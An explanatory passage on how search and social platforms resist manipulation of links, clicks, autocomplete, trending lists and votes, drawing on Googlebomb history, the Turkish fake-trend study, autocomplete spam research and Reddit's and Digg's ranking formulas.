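Google announced an automatic remedy for Googlebombs on January 25, 2007. Moulton and Carattini (2007), in *A quick word about Googlebombs*, wrote that searches for the bombed phrases would typically return articles and discussions about the bombs instead. They said that there were fewer than a hundred well-known bombs, nearly all for obscure phrases, and that Google hadn't made them a high priority. It acted because more and more people thought the results were Google's own opinion or had been entered by hand by its staff. The blog post *Google kills the political Googlebomb* (2007) mentions a similar misunderstanding, in which people credited Google with a joke that came up for "weapons of mass destruction."

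Moulton and Carattini preferred an algorithm to editing the results because it can process large amounts of data and work in many languages. Google's *How we keep Search relevant and useful* later added that correcting one query does not fix its many variations. These are good reasons in general, but staff could have corrected the known bombs by hand, since there were fewer than a hundred. However, Google also wanted to convince people that it did not choose the results, and editing some of them would have made that harder to believe.

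Google didn't explain how it recognized a bomb, but Sullivan ruled out two methods. Ignoring anchor text altogether would have damaged ordinary searches, since the word "books" in thousands of links helps Amazon rank for "books." Requiring a page to contain the words in its links would have buried relevant pages that don't use them. He guessed that Google looked for a sudden burst of identical links to a page when no authoritative site ranked for the phrase.

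In 2006, the White House redirected Bush's biography to a page about all presidents, so Barack Obama inherited the old links and in January 2009 came up first in searches for "failure." Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that Google used one program to find bombs and another to suppress them. The second ran all the time, but the first had to process Google's entire index, so Google had run it only five or six times in 2008. An earlier run had not flagged "failure," but Google ran the program again after the press coverage and it detected the bomb.

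Several of Cutts's readers accused Google of protecting Obama after leaving Bush exposed for years. Cutts replied that staff had changed nothing by hand and would have accepted whatever the program found. The accusation and the reply could both be true, because people decide when to run an automatic system. A fixed schedule would have been easier to defend, though it might have left the bomb in place for longer.

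Some Google bombs survived the fix. "French military victories" still led to a parody page, because Google had aimed the change only at cases where the target wasn't trying to rank for the phrase. Bush remained first for "miserable failure" on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. Search Engine Roundtable's *How Should Google Handle Google Bombs?* (2007) reported that the comedian Stephen Colbert had become Google's result for "greatest living American" by April 2007. In 2009, a reader told Cutts that "white house failure" still returned the president's page, so the algorithm had missed the kind of variation that Google considered a weakness of manual fixes.

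### Bombs and sincere links

A page can also become the top result for an odd phrase without a campaign. In 2003, a satirical page imitated a browser's error message to say that weapons of mass destruction could not be found. Many people liked the page and linked to it independently, which made it Google's first result for "weapons of mass destruction." Some writers called this a Google bomb, but Byrne points out that nobody had organized the links or told people which words to use.

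Sincere links can still produce a lopsided result. The journalist Andrew Orlowski complained in 2003 that "second superpower," a phrase he traced to a New York Times article about world public opinion, had come to mean something else on Google within 42 days. Links from a few prominent bloggers had raised the ranking of an article that applied the phrase to internet users. Byrne replied that the Times article had gone behind a paywall, where Google couldn't index it. A filter for false links would not have helped, because the links were sincere and the Times article was not on the open web.

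Coordination can even improve a result. In March 2004, a New York real estate agent noticed that the first result for "Jew" was an anti-Semitic site. Tatum found no sign of a campaign behind this and thought that the site had risen through its own internal links. Google refused to remove it, explaining that Jewish organizations more often write "Jewish" and that "Jew" had appeared in only about one in 10 million searches. Here too, a small amount of input had a large effect. Daniel Sieradski, the editor of the site Jewschool, asked people to link the word to Wikipedia's article about Jews, and the article took first place in about a month.

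Sieradski's campaign used the same technique as "miserable failure," so a detector that looks only for many identical links would have to treat them alike, even though Wikipedia's article answers the search and Bush's biography didn't. Byrne defends even the pranks, arguing that a bomb works only if many separate people choose to join it, whereas a link farm (a network of sites built to link to each other or to a customer) serves a single party. But willing participants aren't necessarily representative, and Cutts observed that bombs normally involved few people.

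### Penalizing links or ignoring them

A search engine that detects manipulated links can ignore them or punish the site they point to. Punishment seems to be the better deterrent, since a shop that buys spam links to its own site risks losing its ranking. But site owners can't stop strangers from linking to them, so the shop could instead buy $500 worth of spam links to a competitor's site and get the competitor punished. This sabotage works only if Google detects the links, so better detection makes it more reliable.

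Site owners were aware of this. One reader asked Cutts in 2009 what would happen if a competitor bombed a site to get it penalized, and another reported that links of unknown origin were building up. If Google ignores the links instead, the same $500 buys nothing, whichever site the links point to.

Google had been moving in this direction for some time. In 2005 it introduced "nofollow," a label that a website can attach to a link, such as one in a visitor's comment, so that Google gives the target no credit for it. The 2007 fix reduced the effect of the bombers' links. In June 2017, the trade publication Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google penalized egregious link manipulation and ignored the links in other cases.

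Ignoring links also has a drawback. A manipulator who fails loses only the price of the links and can try again, so the operator depends more on its detector. A reasonable compromise is to punish site owners only for what they control. An owner who sells links chose to publish them, but may have had nothing to do with spam links that point to the site.

Google still uses penalties. Under its policies, sites that break the rules may rank lower, sometimes after a human review. According to Search Engine Journal, Google defines link spam as creating links "to or from a site" mainly to manipulate rankings, so incoming links can still count against a site if Google concludes that its owner arranged them. In March 2025, Google changed its definition of spam from deceptive content to deceptive techniques (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content*, 2025). The new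 definition covers a campaign even if every page in it is unobjectionable. Google's current policy also forbids trying to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results.

PageRank has changed too. Brin and Page had suggested a version in which the bored surfer always returns to one page or a selected group of pages, and they thought this could make it "nearly impossible" to deliberately mislead the system. An opinion by the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in the US government's antitrust case against Google, cites evidence describing PageRank today as a measure of distance from a known good source. If Google measures distance this way, the 40 bloggers can't raise the hotel's ranking much by linking to it from obscure sites. They would need a link from a site close to a trusted one, which is harder to get. Honest new sites without such links are at the same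 disadvantage.

### Clicks as a signal

The antitrust case, in which a court found that Google unlawfully maintained its monopoly, also disclosed how much Google learns from its users' behavior. The court's September 2025 opinion on remedies describes a system named Navboost, which combines searches with the clicks that followed them in what a Google witness called "just a giant table." Google trains it on 13 months of data from users worldwide, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. A larger log, Glue, adds the user's location and device type, everything that appeared on the results page, and how long the user stayed there or hovered over a link. Google also records whether people return from a page and how quickly.

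Clicks are harder to fake than links only for popular searches, which have many honest clicks. If a search gets 500,000 honest clicks in 13 months, 1,000 false ones make up 0.2 percent of the total, but if it gets only 50, they make up 95 percent. Rare phrases are therefore as vulnerable to manipulation through clicks as they were through links, unless Google requires a minimum number of clicks or gives less weight to sparse data. Keeping click records for longer also keeps false clicks for longer if nobody removes them.

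Google's spam policies have a section on machine-generated traffic, but when a few hundred people agree to search for a phrase and click on the same result, their traffic is not machine-generated. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* describes detecting spam through manual review combined with other methods, and explains that the company limits what it reveals because spammers would use the details. This secrecy may delay spammers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well Google filters clicks.

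An outsider could still test this by asking volunteers to search for a rare phrase and click on one of the lower results. A rise in that result's ranking would prove little, because rankings change anyway and public discussion of the test might produce new links. A better test would use many phrases, choose at random which ones receive clicks, recruit the volunteers privately, and check whether the effect fades after they stop clicking. It should also compare the volunteers with a script, because if only the volunteers' clicks raise rankings, Google's filter catches automated clicks but misses coordinated clicks by people.

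Clicks can mislead even when users aren't trying to manipulate the results. People often click on a result because it comes first, and many of those who searched for "failure" and visited the White House site presumably wanted to see the joke. A system that treated clicks as evidence of relevance would have counted theirs in favor of the result the bombers had promoted. Human raters are more useful as a check, because they don't choose what to search for and their job is to judge whether the page answers the question. According to the court, Google trained a ranking model, RankEmbed, on a combination of search logs and raters' scores. But raters cost money and can assess only a tiny fraction of searches.

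The court ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the click data behind Glue and RankEmbed, but not the models or the raters' scores. Any false clicks that remain in that data could distort the competitors' search results too, and the competitors would have fewer ways to detect them. Privacy protections will remove some of the data. A witness testified that Google's filters had excluded 99 percent of queries from a similar disclosure in Europe. Dropping rare queries to protect individuals also removes those that are easiest to manipulate, but competitors want the data largely because it helps with unusual searches.

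### Judging a candidate signal

A designer can put a proposed signal through three checks before the system learns from it.

1. Estimate the cost to fake it. Multiply the price of one false contribution by the number needed to change the result, and do this for the rarest query or least-reviewed item, not the average one. For "soggy waffle palace," the answer is three links, which three bloggers can supply for free in a few minutes. If the cost is below what the result is worth, require more evidence before acting on the signal, or give it less weight where honest input is scarce.

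2. List who benefits. This includes sellers and political campaigners, but also people who only want a laugh and will each contribute a minute of their time, as Mathes's readers did. Then ask who would benefit if the system punished the apparent culprit. If a competitor could frame somebody, discount the suspicious input and reserve penalties for conduct that the culprit controls.

3. Find a second signal that can contradict it. The second signal should not depend on the first, as clicks do when people click on whatever links have pushed to the top. Decide in advance what the system will do when the two disagree. A search engine might hold back a page that has hundreds of new links but that raters consider irrelevant, and show pages that discuss the phrase until somebody has looked into it.

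## Building autocomplete and trending lists from user activity

Search engines use links and clicks to help rank existing pages, but autocomplete and trending lists take their entries directly from what users type. Autocomplete suggests ways to finish a search as someone types it, and a trending list shows what a platform's users have suddenly started posting about. A group can get a phrase onto either list with enough searches or posts, even if it has no page to promote. Trending lists are especially vulnerable because they have to react within minutes to changes that are still small.

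### What to count, and over how long

A platform can rank topics by their total volume or by how fast they are growing. Totals are hard to change, but a list based on them would show much the same topics every day. Twitter, now X, ranked by growth. In 2010, when users asked whether it was blocking #wikileaks, Twitter replied that its list showed the "hottest emerging topics, not just what's most popular." A term qualified only when its volume rose sharply above the usual level, and discussion of WikiLeaks hadn't risen quickly enough. Ranking by growth favors new subjects, including a slogan that nobody used before today, over subjects that people discuss steadily.

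Suppose that at noon, 500 accounts each post a new slogan calling for a boycott of a hotel, all within five minutes. At 12:05, the platform has these counts:

| Topic | Posts in the past 24 hours | Usual posts in five minutes | Posts in the latest five minutes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 43,205 | 150 | 155 | 5 |
| Soccer | 28,790 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Rail strike | 2,536 | 8 | 240 | 232 |
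| Hotel boycott | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The boycott ranks last by daily total, with less than 1 percent of the posts. On a real platform, hundreds of other topics would also rank above it. It ranks first by the latest five minutes, with an increase more than twice that of a real strike. Requiring a minimum number of posts would keep the boycott off the list, but it would also exclude real news from small towns.

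A longer window helps only if the operator is willing to wait. If people keep posting about the strike at the same rate, it will have 2,880 posts between noon and 1 p.m., which is 2,784 more than usual. The boycott will still have 500 unless its organizers keep posting, and they would need more than five times as many to match the strike. At 12:05, however, an hourly count would also rank the boycott higher, because neither topic has had time to gain more posts. The operator would have to hold new topics back until they had lasted a while, which is reasonable for a strike but would delay urgent news such as an earthquake.

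Counting accounts instead of posts keeps one account from inflating a slogan's count by posting it 500 times, but it doesn't help when many accounts each post once. Twitter's engineers wrote in 2017 that they considered the diversity of the people and tweets behind a term as well as its volume, according to *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* by Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues. This makes an attack harder, but Sybil accounts can imitate that diversity.

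Designers also have to decide whether a post still counts after its author deletes it. The simplest program adds one to a count for each new post and doesn't subtract deleted posts. Subtracting them takes more work, because the program has to record which counts each post went into. Twitter didn't account for deletions, and attackers in Turkey made a business of exploiting this.

### Fake trends in Turkey

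*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) explains how the attack worked. Astroturfing is the imitation of a grassroots campaign. One party controlled many accounts, and each posted the target phrase once, at about the same time. A program surrounded the phrase with random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel," which meant nothing but passed Twitter's spam filters. The accounts then deleted their posts, usually within ten minutes. Twitter refreshed its trending list every five minutes without checking whether the posts still existed. In 71 percent of the cases the researchers could time, the attackers had deleted all the sampled posts before the phrase reached the list.

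Deleting the posts helped the attackers in several ways. Users who clicked on the new trend found almost nothing there, so the customer who had ordered it could post first. Nobody could report the deleted posts as spam. The attackers could also use other people's accounts, because the owners were unlikely to notice a post that vanished within minutes. Elmas and colleagues examined 1,031 of the accounts and found that 486 appeared to belong to real people, who posted original messages and talked with others. They reached 13 owners and confirmed that an attacker had partial control of each account. Twitter could not ban such accounts without punishing the victims.

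The researchers searched a 1 percent sample of all tweets for this pattern. They labeled a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted nonsense posts about it (about 400 on the whole platform) and more than 45 percent of the nonsense posts about it had been deleted. They found over 19,000 fake trends from June 2015 to September 2019, and over 108,000 accounts that had promoted them. On hand-labeled trends, the rule produced no false positives and missed about 1 percent of the attacks. The rule works so well because the attackers never had to vary their method, and they could easily evade it if they did.

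The paper's best-known figure is that fake trends made up at least 20 percent of the top ten worldwide. This is a daily average, 19.7 percent before rounding, from June 18 to September 1, 2019. Istanbul reran its mayoral election during that period, which may have raised demand for fake trends. On the other hand, a 1 percent sample misses some attacks. In Turkey, fake trends averaged 47.5 percent of the top five.

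Attackers also faked locations to make support look widespread. Tweets about the attacked trends made up a quarter of the collected tweets but more than three-quarters of those with a location attached. When the researchers followed a group of the accounts for a week, 384 of them tagged tweets with more than one location. Judging by those tags, these accounts had traveled an average of 24,582 kilometers. A platform that rewards topics for being popular in many cities should therefore use locations it can verify itself.

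Elmas and colleagues suggested that Twitter subtract deleted posts from a trend's count or heavily penalize the trend for each one. Subtraction is safer because opponents of a genuine campaign could exploit a heavy penalty. They could post its slogan from 400 accounts and then delete the posts to push the campaign off the list, much as a shop could once buy spam links to get a competitor punished. With subtraction, deleted posts would help neither side. Attackers could respond by leaving their posts up, but then users could report the posts as spam, and the owners of the hijacked accounts could notice them.

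Ordinary users took up some fake trends and made them real. In September 2018, attackers put a slogan meaning "Syrians get out" on Turkey's trending list, where it attracted wide attention, most of it hostile to the slogan. At least five academic studies later attributed the trend to ordinary users, because the posts that started it were gone by the time the researchers collected their data.

Schlessinger and colleagues tried to measure how much the list itself contributes. They used 418 of the Turkish hashtags and 75 from India's 2019 election, which Bharatiya Janata Party volunteers had promoted by posting prewritten messages at agreed times. No outside event had prompted these hashtags, so the researchers could look for the list's effect by removing the campaigners' own posts and counting new ones by people who followed nobody using the hashtag. Reaching the list increased these tweets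 by 60 to 130 percent within five minutes, or only about one extra tweet a minute. The estimate doesn't include people who read the slogan without posting, who may be the audience a campaign cares about most.

The Indian volunteers were real people using their own accounts, and 62 of their 75 campaigns reached the national list. Counting distinct people or subtracting deleted posts would not have excluded these campaigns. To treat such campaigns differently from spontaneous interest, a platform has to look for copied text and synchronized posting, and then decide whether supporters who openly cooperate have done anything wrong.

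### Suspensions, and what X does now

Twitter repeatedly removed or disabled thousands of the Turkish accounts at a time, but the attackers soon started using others. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, found this pattern by identifying about 212,000 accounts and comparing when each had started and stopped attacking. Of the accounts that survived, 65 percent had first attacked more than a year after their creation, so a rule against new accounts would have missed most of them. The attackers probably kept accounts in reserve or bought old ones from somebody who did.

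Fake trends fell from 47 percent of Turkey's top five in the summer of 2019 to 21 percent in 2020, although Elmas could not tell whether Twitter had blocked attacks or customers had lost interest during the pandemic. The share averaged 30 percent for most of 2021. In October and November of that year, more than 10,000 accounts stopped attacking, and by March 2022 the share was down to 10 percent. By November it had doubled. In February 2023, 200 accounts posting within the same minute put a complaint about Elon Musk at the top of the Turkish list and in eighth place worldwide. The attacks continued that April, a month before Turkey's elections. Suspensions reduced the attacks for only a few months at a time. Changing how Twitter counted deleted posts would have affected every account the attackers had, including those in reserve.

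According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, the current system leaves out posts from accounts X doesn't consider credible, such as new accounts with few followers, and tracks each topic's volume over several lengths of time. Leaving out those posts would do little against old or hijacked accounts. Tracking volume could stop a brief burst if X also requires topics to do well over the longer periods, but X doesn't explain how it combines them. X also doesn't mention deleted posts, so copying these safeguards may not stop this attack.

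X ranks candidate trends with two models, one of which learns continuously from users' clicks (online learning), so a fake trend that makes people curious can attract clicks that help keep it on the list. Users can report a trend as spam, but X's accounts of what this does differ. X tells users that reports influence the trends shown across the platform, while its engineers say a report hides the trend only from the person who reported it. If the engineers' account is complete, mass reporting can't remove a trend for other users, which protects genuine trends from coordinated groups but also prevents honest users from removing fake ones for others.

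In a separate FAQ, X says it monitors trends manually and may keep a topic off the list until more context is available. The FAQ still mentions preparations for the 2020 US election, so it may not describe the company's current staffing.

*X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported that X had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, including 200 whose posts could manipulate debate about American AI and energy policy. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the accounts X had blamed for opposition to data centers got no engagement. This suggests that they persuaded few people directly, but accounts with no readers can still inflate counts of user activity.

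### How past searches become predictions

Google's autocomplete predictions start from searches other people have made. When someone types "best star trek," Google looks for common searches that begin this way, such as "best star trek series." It adjusts the list for language, location and the person's own history. It may also show a search that is rising quickly ahead of one that is more common overall, for example after a team wins a big game. For a long and unusual search, Google may predict only the next few words, because too few people have typed all of it before.

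Suggestions also influence the searches the system learns from. People choose a suggestion partly because it is there, and if the system counts their choice as an ordinary search, the suggestion becomes more popular. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, calls this a destructive feedback loop, since even people who click on an offensive suggestion out of shock or confusion add to its count. An operator could weaken the loop by giving less weight to searches that began with a click on a suggestion, but would then learn less about which suggestions people find useful.

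Hiemstra tried to avoid search logs altogether by taking suggestions from the clickable text of links on about half a billion web pages. The test used searches that people had made on AOL in 2006. A method scored 1 if it listed the person's actual search first, 0.5 if it listed it second, and so on. These are the averages:

| Typed so far | Suggestions from past searches | Suggestions from link text |
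|---|---|---|
| 3 characters | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| 1 word | 0.271 | 0.251 |
| 2 words | 0.354 | 0.415 |

Link text did better once a person had typed two words, even though the pages dated from 2009 and the searches from 2006. It did worse early on, when a good suggestion saves the most typing. Hiemstra acknowledged that links might be slower to reflect news and that people can manipulate them too. The experiment kept any text that appeared at least 15 times, so the 40 bloggers who linked to a hotel as "soggy waffle palace" could have made their joke appear as a suggestion.

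### Looking for manipulated suggestions

To manipulate autocomplete, a group searches for the phrase it wants to promote until the phrase looks popular. Wang, Mi and colleagues, in *Game of Missuggestions*, tried to measure how common this was without access to search engine logs. Over three months in 2017, they collected 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo, each paired with the words that produced it. Checking the search results for every pair would have taken too long and burdened the search engines, so they started with a filter based only on the wording of each pair.

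To compare each suggestion with what the user had typed, the filter represented words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and measured the distance between the two phrases. It also looked for rare words, because manipulated suggestions usually name a particular product, while honest ones tend to be general ("reviews," "companies"). The filter flagged about 1 million pairs of typed phrases and suggestions as suspicious.

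A second program checked the flagged suggestions by comparing the search results with and without each one. For the search "online backup free download," for example, the filter flagged both a well-known backup program and an obscure one that installed adware. The well-known program appeared often in the top 20 results for the original words, but the obscure one didn't appear even in the top 100. The second program also checked how many results each search returned and how popular the sites were. Wang and colleagues reasoned that spreading pages about a product across many reputable sites is much harder than faking searches. The search results were therefore partly independent evidence, although the researchers also found manipulators who had hacked other people's websites to insert their phrases.

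The system classified about 383,000 suggestions as manipulated. They made up at least 0.48 percent of Google's suggestions in the collection, 0.37 percent of Bing's and 0.2 percent of Yahoo's. Payday lenders, whose advertisements Google had banned, were getting their names into its suggestions instead. Manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for legitimate ones. Both averages may be too low because the study tracked suggestions for only three months.

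A few searches a day may be enough to manipulate autocomplete. Wang and colleagues paid for a campaign to promote a phrase of their own and tracked visits to a test website they had set up. The site averaged 5.4 visits a day, from a total of 102 machines, and within a month the phrase was the first suggestion. The campaign's workers were real people who searched from many places and clicked on the results, so a filter for automated traffic would probably have missed them.

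In tests on labeled examples, 96.23 percent of the suggestions that the system flagged were manipulated (its precision), and it caught 95.63 percent of the manipulated ones (its recall). These scores are based on only 150 manipulated and 300 legitimate examples. The manipulated examples came from companies that had posted them online to advertise their services, so the system learned to recognize manipulation that companies chose to publicize. The researchers picked the legitimate examples by hand, which may have left out doubtful cases.

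We also can't judge from the scores how reliable the figure of 383,000 is. On the labeled examples, a system with this precision and recall would wrongly flag about 2 percent of legitimate suggestions. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged more than 2 million of the 114 million pairs, far more than the roughly 460,000 it flagged in total. Its error rate on legitimate suggestions must have been much lower on the full collection, but we can't tell from the labeled examples how much lower.

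Better evidence comes from a check of 1,000 pairs, in which Wang and colleagues put the system's precision at 95.4 percent. But they judged suggestions by whether they promoted something too obscure to stand out on its own and whether they conflicted with what the user wanted. The system looked for much the same signs, so the check could count its mistakes as correct. For example, a divorce lawyer in Phoenix may be unknown to most of the web and still have clients who search for the name. The researchers admitted that it was hard to verify that the suggestions they found were manipulated. No one knows how many manipulated suggestions the system missed in the full collection, either. Google could settle many of these cases by checking its logs to see whether the searches for a phrase came from a few machines or from people who also searched for a long list of other promoted phrases.

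### Blocking predictions

Google mostly judges autocomplete predictions by their content, regardless of who made the searches behind them. Google prohibits predictions that support or oppose a politician or party, make claims about the integrity of an election, or promote dangerous health claims. It also prohibits disparaging terms next to a person's name and poorly supported accusations of serious wrongdoing. Automated systems try to block these predictions before anyone sees them. When the systems miss one, users can report it, and staff remove it along with close variations.

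This approach saves Google from having to judge whether a campaign was sincere, but it also removes sincere complaints. Hiemstra describes a French case from 2010, in which an appeals court ordered Google to stop suggesting the word for "scam" after the name of a distance-learning company. Google argued that people had really searched for that phrase. Those people could have been cheated students, a competitor's friends, or people who had seen the suggestion and wondered about it. If the company had cheated students, the order deprived future students of a warning.

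Content rules also miss most commercial manipulation, because a promoted term such as the name of an obscure backup program isn't hateful or violent. Google's policy of blocking predictions that are unlikely to lead to reliable content is more useful in such cases. Like the second step in Wang and colleagues' system, it checks what people have typed against what is on the web.

Google concedes that its systems block some useful predictions, especially those that include people's names, but argues that anyone can still type the whole search. That is true, though typing it all is less convenient on a phone, and some people still take a missing suggestion as a sign of bias.

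Google faced this suspicion in July 2024. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, Google's autocomplete offered no predictions about the assassination attempt. In a letter to Senator Roger Marshall, Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, wrote that the company blocked predictions about hypothetical violence against current political figures but not historical ones such as Harry Truman. The block was still in place after the shooting, when the violence was no longer hypothetical. Isakowitz called these protections out of date and said Google had begun to improve them. He blamed a separate bug for the lack of relevant predictions for "President Donald." The same bug had affected searches for Barack Obama, and "vice president k" had produced no predictions either. Those examples make a technical fault more plausible than a political decision, although the letter is Google's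 own account.

Somebody needs to review a block on hypothetical events when such an event happens. Google could have its systems alert staff when several established news organizations report an attack on a person the block covers. Google also tries to withhold predictions about unconfirmed rumors after major news events, so in the hours after a shooting it would have to relax the block while relying more on the rumor restriction.

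Human editors can make such decisions quickly, but people may distrust them too. Facebook had a Trending list from 2014 to 2018. In 2016, after former workers alleged that the list's editors suppressed conservative news, Facebook dismissed the editors and relied more on its algorithm. Within days, the list featured a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly.

### Whether removing a suggestion changes what people search for

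In December 2016, the British newspaper The Observer reported that Google suggested "are Jews evil" to people who typed "are Jews." Google removed the suggestion and said it had acted within hours of learning of the problem, according to Jewish Ledger's *Google removes 'are Jews evil' search suggestion*. In *Hidden Hate*, a report for two British charities, the former Google data scientist Stephens-Davidowitz (2019) compared searches in the United Kingdom during the 12 months before and after the removal. Among questions about Jews, the share about whether they were evil was about 10 percent lower afterward. Stephens-Davidowitz concluded that the suggestion had led people to make the search.

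The conclusion is plausible, because a suggestion puts a question in front of people who meant to ask something else. But the comparison had no control group, such as a similar question that Google continued to suggest. The same report found that antisemitic searches in Britain were declining overall, so this one might have become less common anyway. It also found that news coverage can change such searches considerably, as when they rose by 30 percent in the days after Israel won the Eurovision Song Contest in 2018. The removal followed news coverage, which may have made some people curious about the question and others ashamed to ask it. Finally, the 10 percent refers to a share of questions about Jews, which would also fall if people asked this question just as often but asked more of the other questions about Jews.

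Google could test the effect better without showing the suggestion to anyone again, because its logs should distinguish people who clicked on the suggestion from those who typed the whole question. If the suggestion caused searches that people would not otherwise have made, typed questions should have risen by less than clicks fell after the removal. If they rose by as much, the suggestion had mainly saved people some typing.

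## Weighing votes on Digg and Reddit

On Digg and Reddit, users submit links and vote on them, and the votes determine which links most visitors see. Digg launched in 2004 and had 40 million monthly users at its peak, according to Fortune (2025). Reddit followed in 2005. Voting expresses an opinion more directly than linking or searching does, but it takes almost no effort, so each site had to decide who could vote and how much each vote would count. Reddit's ranking formula gave a post's first votes far more weight than later ones. When Digg discounted votes from people who habitually voted together, its most active users protested.

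### Reddit's "hot" formula

Reddit used to publish its code, and Coderwall, a site for programmers, reproduces the function that ordered posts on the "hot" page. The formula is historical, because Reddit has since closed its code and may rank posts differently now. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, it was:

hot = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + t / 45,000

Here t is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the time of posting. Newer posts start with a higher value, and a post's value doesn't fall as it ages, so the site needs to recalculate that value only when somebody votes on the post.

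The logarithm rises by 1 each time the net score (upvotes minus downvotes) grows tenfold, and 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours. A post with a score of 100 therefore ranks the same as a post with a score of 10 that appeared 12.5 hours later. The first ten votes matter as much as the next ninety, which was deliberate, according to a comment in the copy of the code kept by Blender, an open-source graphics project.

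It also gives manipulators a reason to vote early, while a post's score is low. Five false upvotes that raise a new post's score from 1 to 6 improve its ranking as much as posting it 9.7 hours later would. On a post with a score of 1,000, the same five votes have the effect of posting it about 97 seconds later.

Early downvotes could do even more. In Coderwall's version, a post whose score fell to zero lost its entire time bonus, which by the end of 2013 was more than 5,600 points, while a million upvotes added only 6. If a new post had one upvote, a single downvote put it below every post with a positive score, however old. *Reddit algo can be simplified as*, by the programmer anands, gives a simpler version that subtracts the logarithm for negative scores and leaves the time bonus alone, so a score of −10 lowers a post only as much as being 12.5 hours older would. This protects posts much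 better against a few hostile early voters, but it also keeps spam visible for longer.

Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, reduces the value of an early lead by making posts fall in the ranking faster. It divides the logarithm of (score + 3) by (hours since posting + 2) raised to the power 1.8. The post with five false votes then takes 35 minutes, instead of 9.7 hours, to sink to the level of a brand-new post with a score of 1. But a post with a score of 1,000 sinks to that level in under three hours, so people who visit once a day will miss most of what others liked.

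### Ranking by a confidence bound

In 2009, Reddit announced a different method for comments, where a good late reply should be able to overtake a mediocre early one. Blender's copy of the code refers readers to an essay by the programmer Evan Miller, who recommended ranking by the lower bound of a confidence interval. The method treats a comment's votes as a sample of what all readers would think, and estimates the lowest approval rate that is still plausible. If p is the share of upvotes, n is the number of votes and z is 1.96 (for 95 percent confidence), the bound is:

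[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score | Share of upvotes | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 0.57 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 80% | 0.71 |
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 60% | 0.56 |

Ranking by net score would put the divisive comment with 500 votes first, and ranking by share of upvotes would put the comment with five votes first. Ranking by the lower bound favors the comment that 80 of 100 people liked. The lower bound does not depend on posting time, so an early comment has no built-in advantage.

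The calculation assumes the voters decided independently. If the author of the five-vote comment adds five more upvotes from Sybil accounts, its bound rises to 0.72 and it overtakes the first-place comment, which has a hundred votes. *Upvotes and downvotes on Reddit and information cascades* (2024) discusses a scientist on Reddit who could open a ten-vote gap by using several accounts to upvote his own comment and downvote somebody else's. If a rival comment also had five upvotes and no downvotes, five false downvotes would cut its bound from 0.57 to 0.24.

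### Why early votes compound

An early vote attracts more votes partly by making a post easier to find. *Measurement and Analysis of an Online Content Voting Network* (2009) found that reaching Digg's front page multiplied a story's votes and comments by about five, while stories that failed to get there quickly lost 95 percent of their activity.

The score itself can also influence voters. To separate this influence from the quality of comments, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly selected 4,049 of 101,281 new comments to receive an upvote and 1,942 to receive a downvote, and left the rest alone as a control group. Because the votes were assigned at random, any later difference in ratings between the groups could be attributed to them.

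The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than a comparable comment in the control group. These comments had final ratings 25 percent higher on average, and MIT News reported that they were 30 percent more likely to end up with very high ratings. A false downvote drew more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

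At least part of the effect of the extra votes was a change in voters' opinions, rather than in who voted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained that the team had followed the same users over time and found that people in the same subgroups upvoted at different rates. The team found little sign that the extra votes drew different kinds of people.

The percentages may not apply elsewhere. Upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. The sociologist Duncan Watts wondered whether the site's users were unusually positive, which would help explain why they corrected downvotes but not upvotes. The experiment also doesn't show that downvoting attacks are harmless, because under a formula like Reddit's old one, a downvoted post may sink before anyone can see it and correct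 the score.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* objects more generally that when an inferior option gets an early lead, the better one usually catches up. A hotel that collects reviews for years has time for this to happen, but a news post may have only a day.

### Digg's heavy users

New stories on Digg entered a queue at a rate of one or two a minute, and Digg promoted a story to the front page if it got enough votes within a day. Lerman (2008), in *Social Information Processing in Social News Aggregation*, tracked the technology section in May 2006 and found that promotion took about 43 votes. Of 2,858 stories submitted in roughly a day, 98 reached the front page. Fourteen of the site's top-ranked users submitted about half of those 98. Their stories averaged 600 votes, compared with 1,050 for stories from lower-ranked users, so greater popularity with readers doesn't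 explain their promotion.

Lerman thought a story's chance of reaching the front page depended on how many followers its submitter had. Digg users could follow others by listing them as friends, and could then see what those friends had submitted or voted for. In a simple model of the site, a story that 90 percent of viewers would vote for got at most 39 votes if its submitter had no followers, because newer stories pushed it down the queue too fast. A story that only 10 percent would vote for reached the front page if its submitter had 400 followers.

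The 2009 study of Digg concluded that friends had little influence on how most users voted. Both findings can be right, since a few dozen loyal followers can provide 43 votes even if everyone else ignores their friends. These followers don't need to conspire, because people who routinely vote for a friend's stories have much the same effect as an organized bloc.

Influence over the front page was also worth money. Digg published a ranking of its top users until February 2007, when it hid the list because marketers were paying people on it to promote products. Digg posed as a customer to catch one top user, then banned him. Another top user later charged $700 a story, plus $500 if it reached the front page.

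### Discounting votes from people who agree

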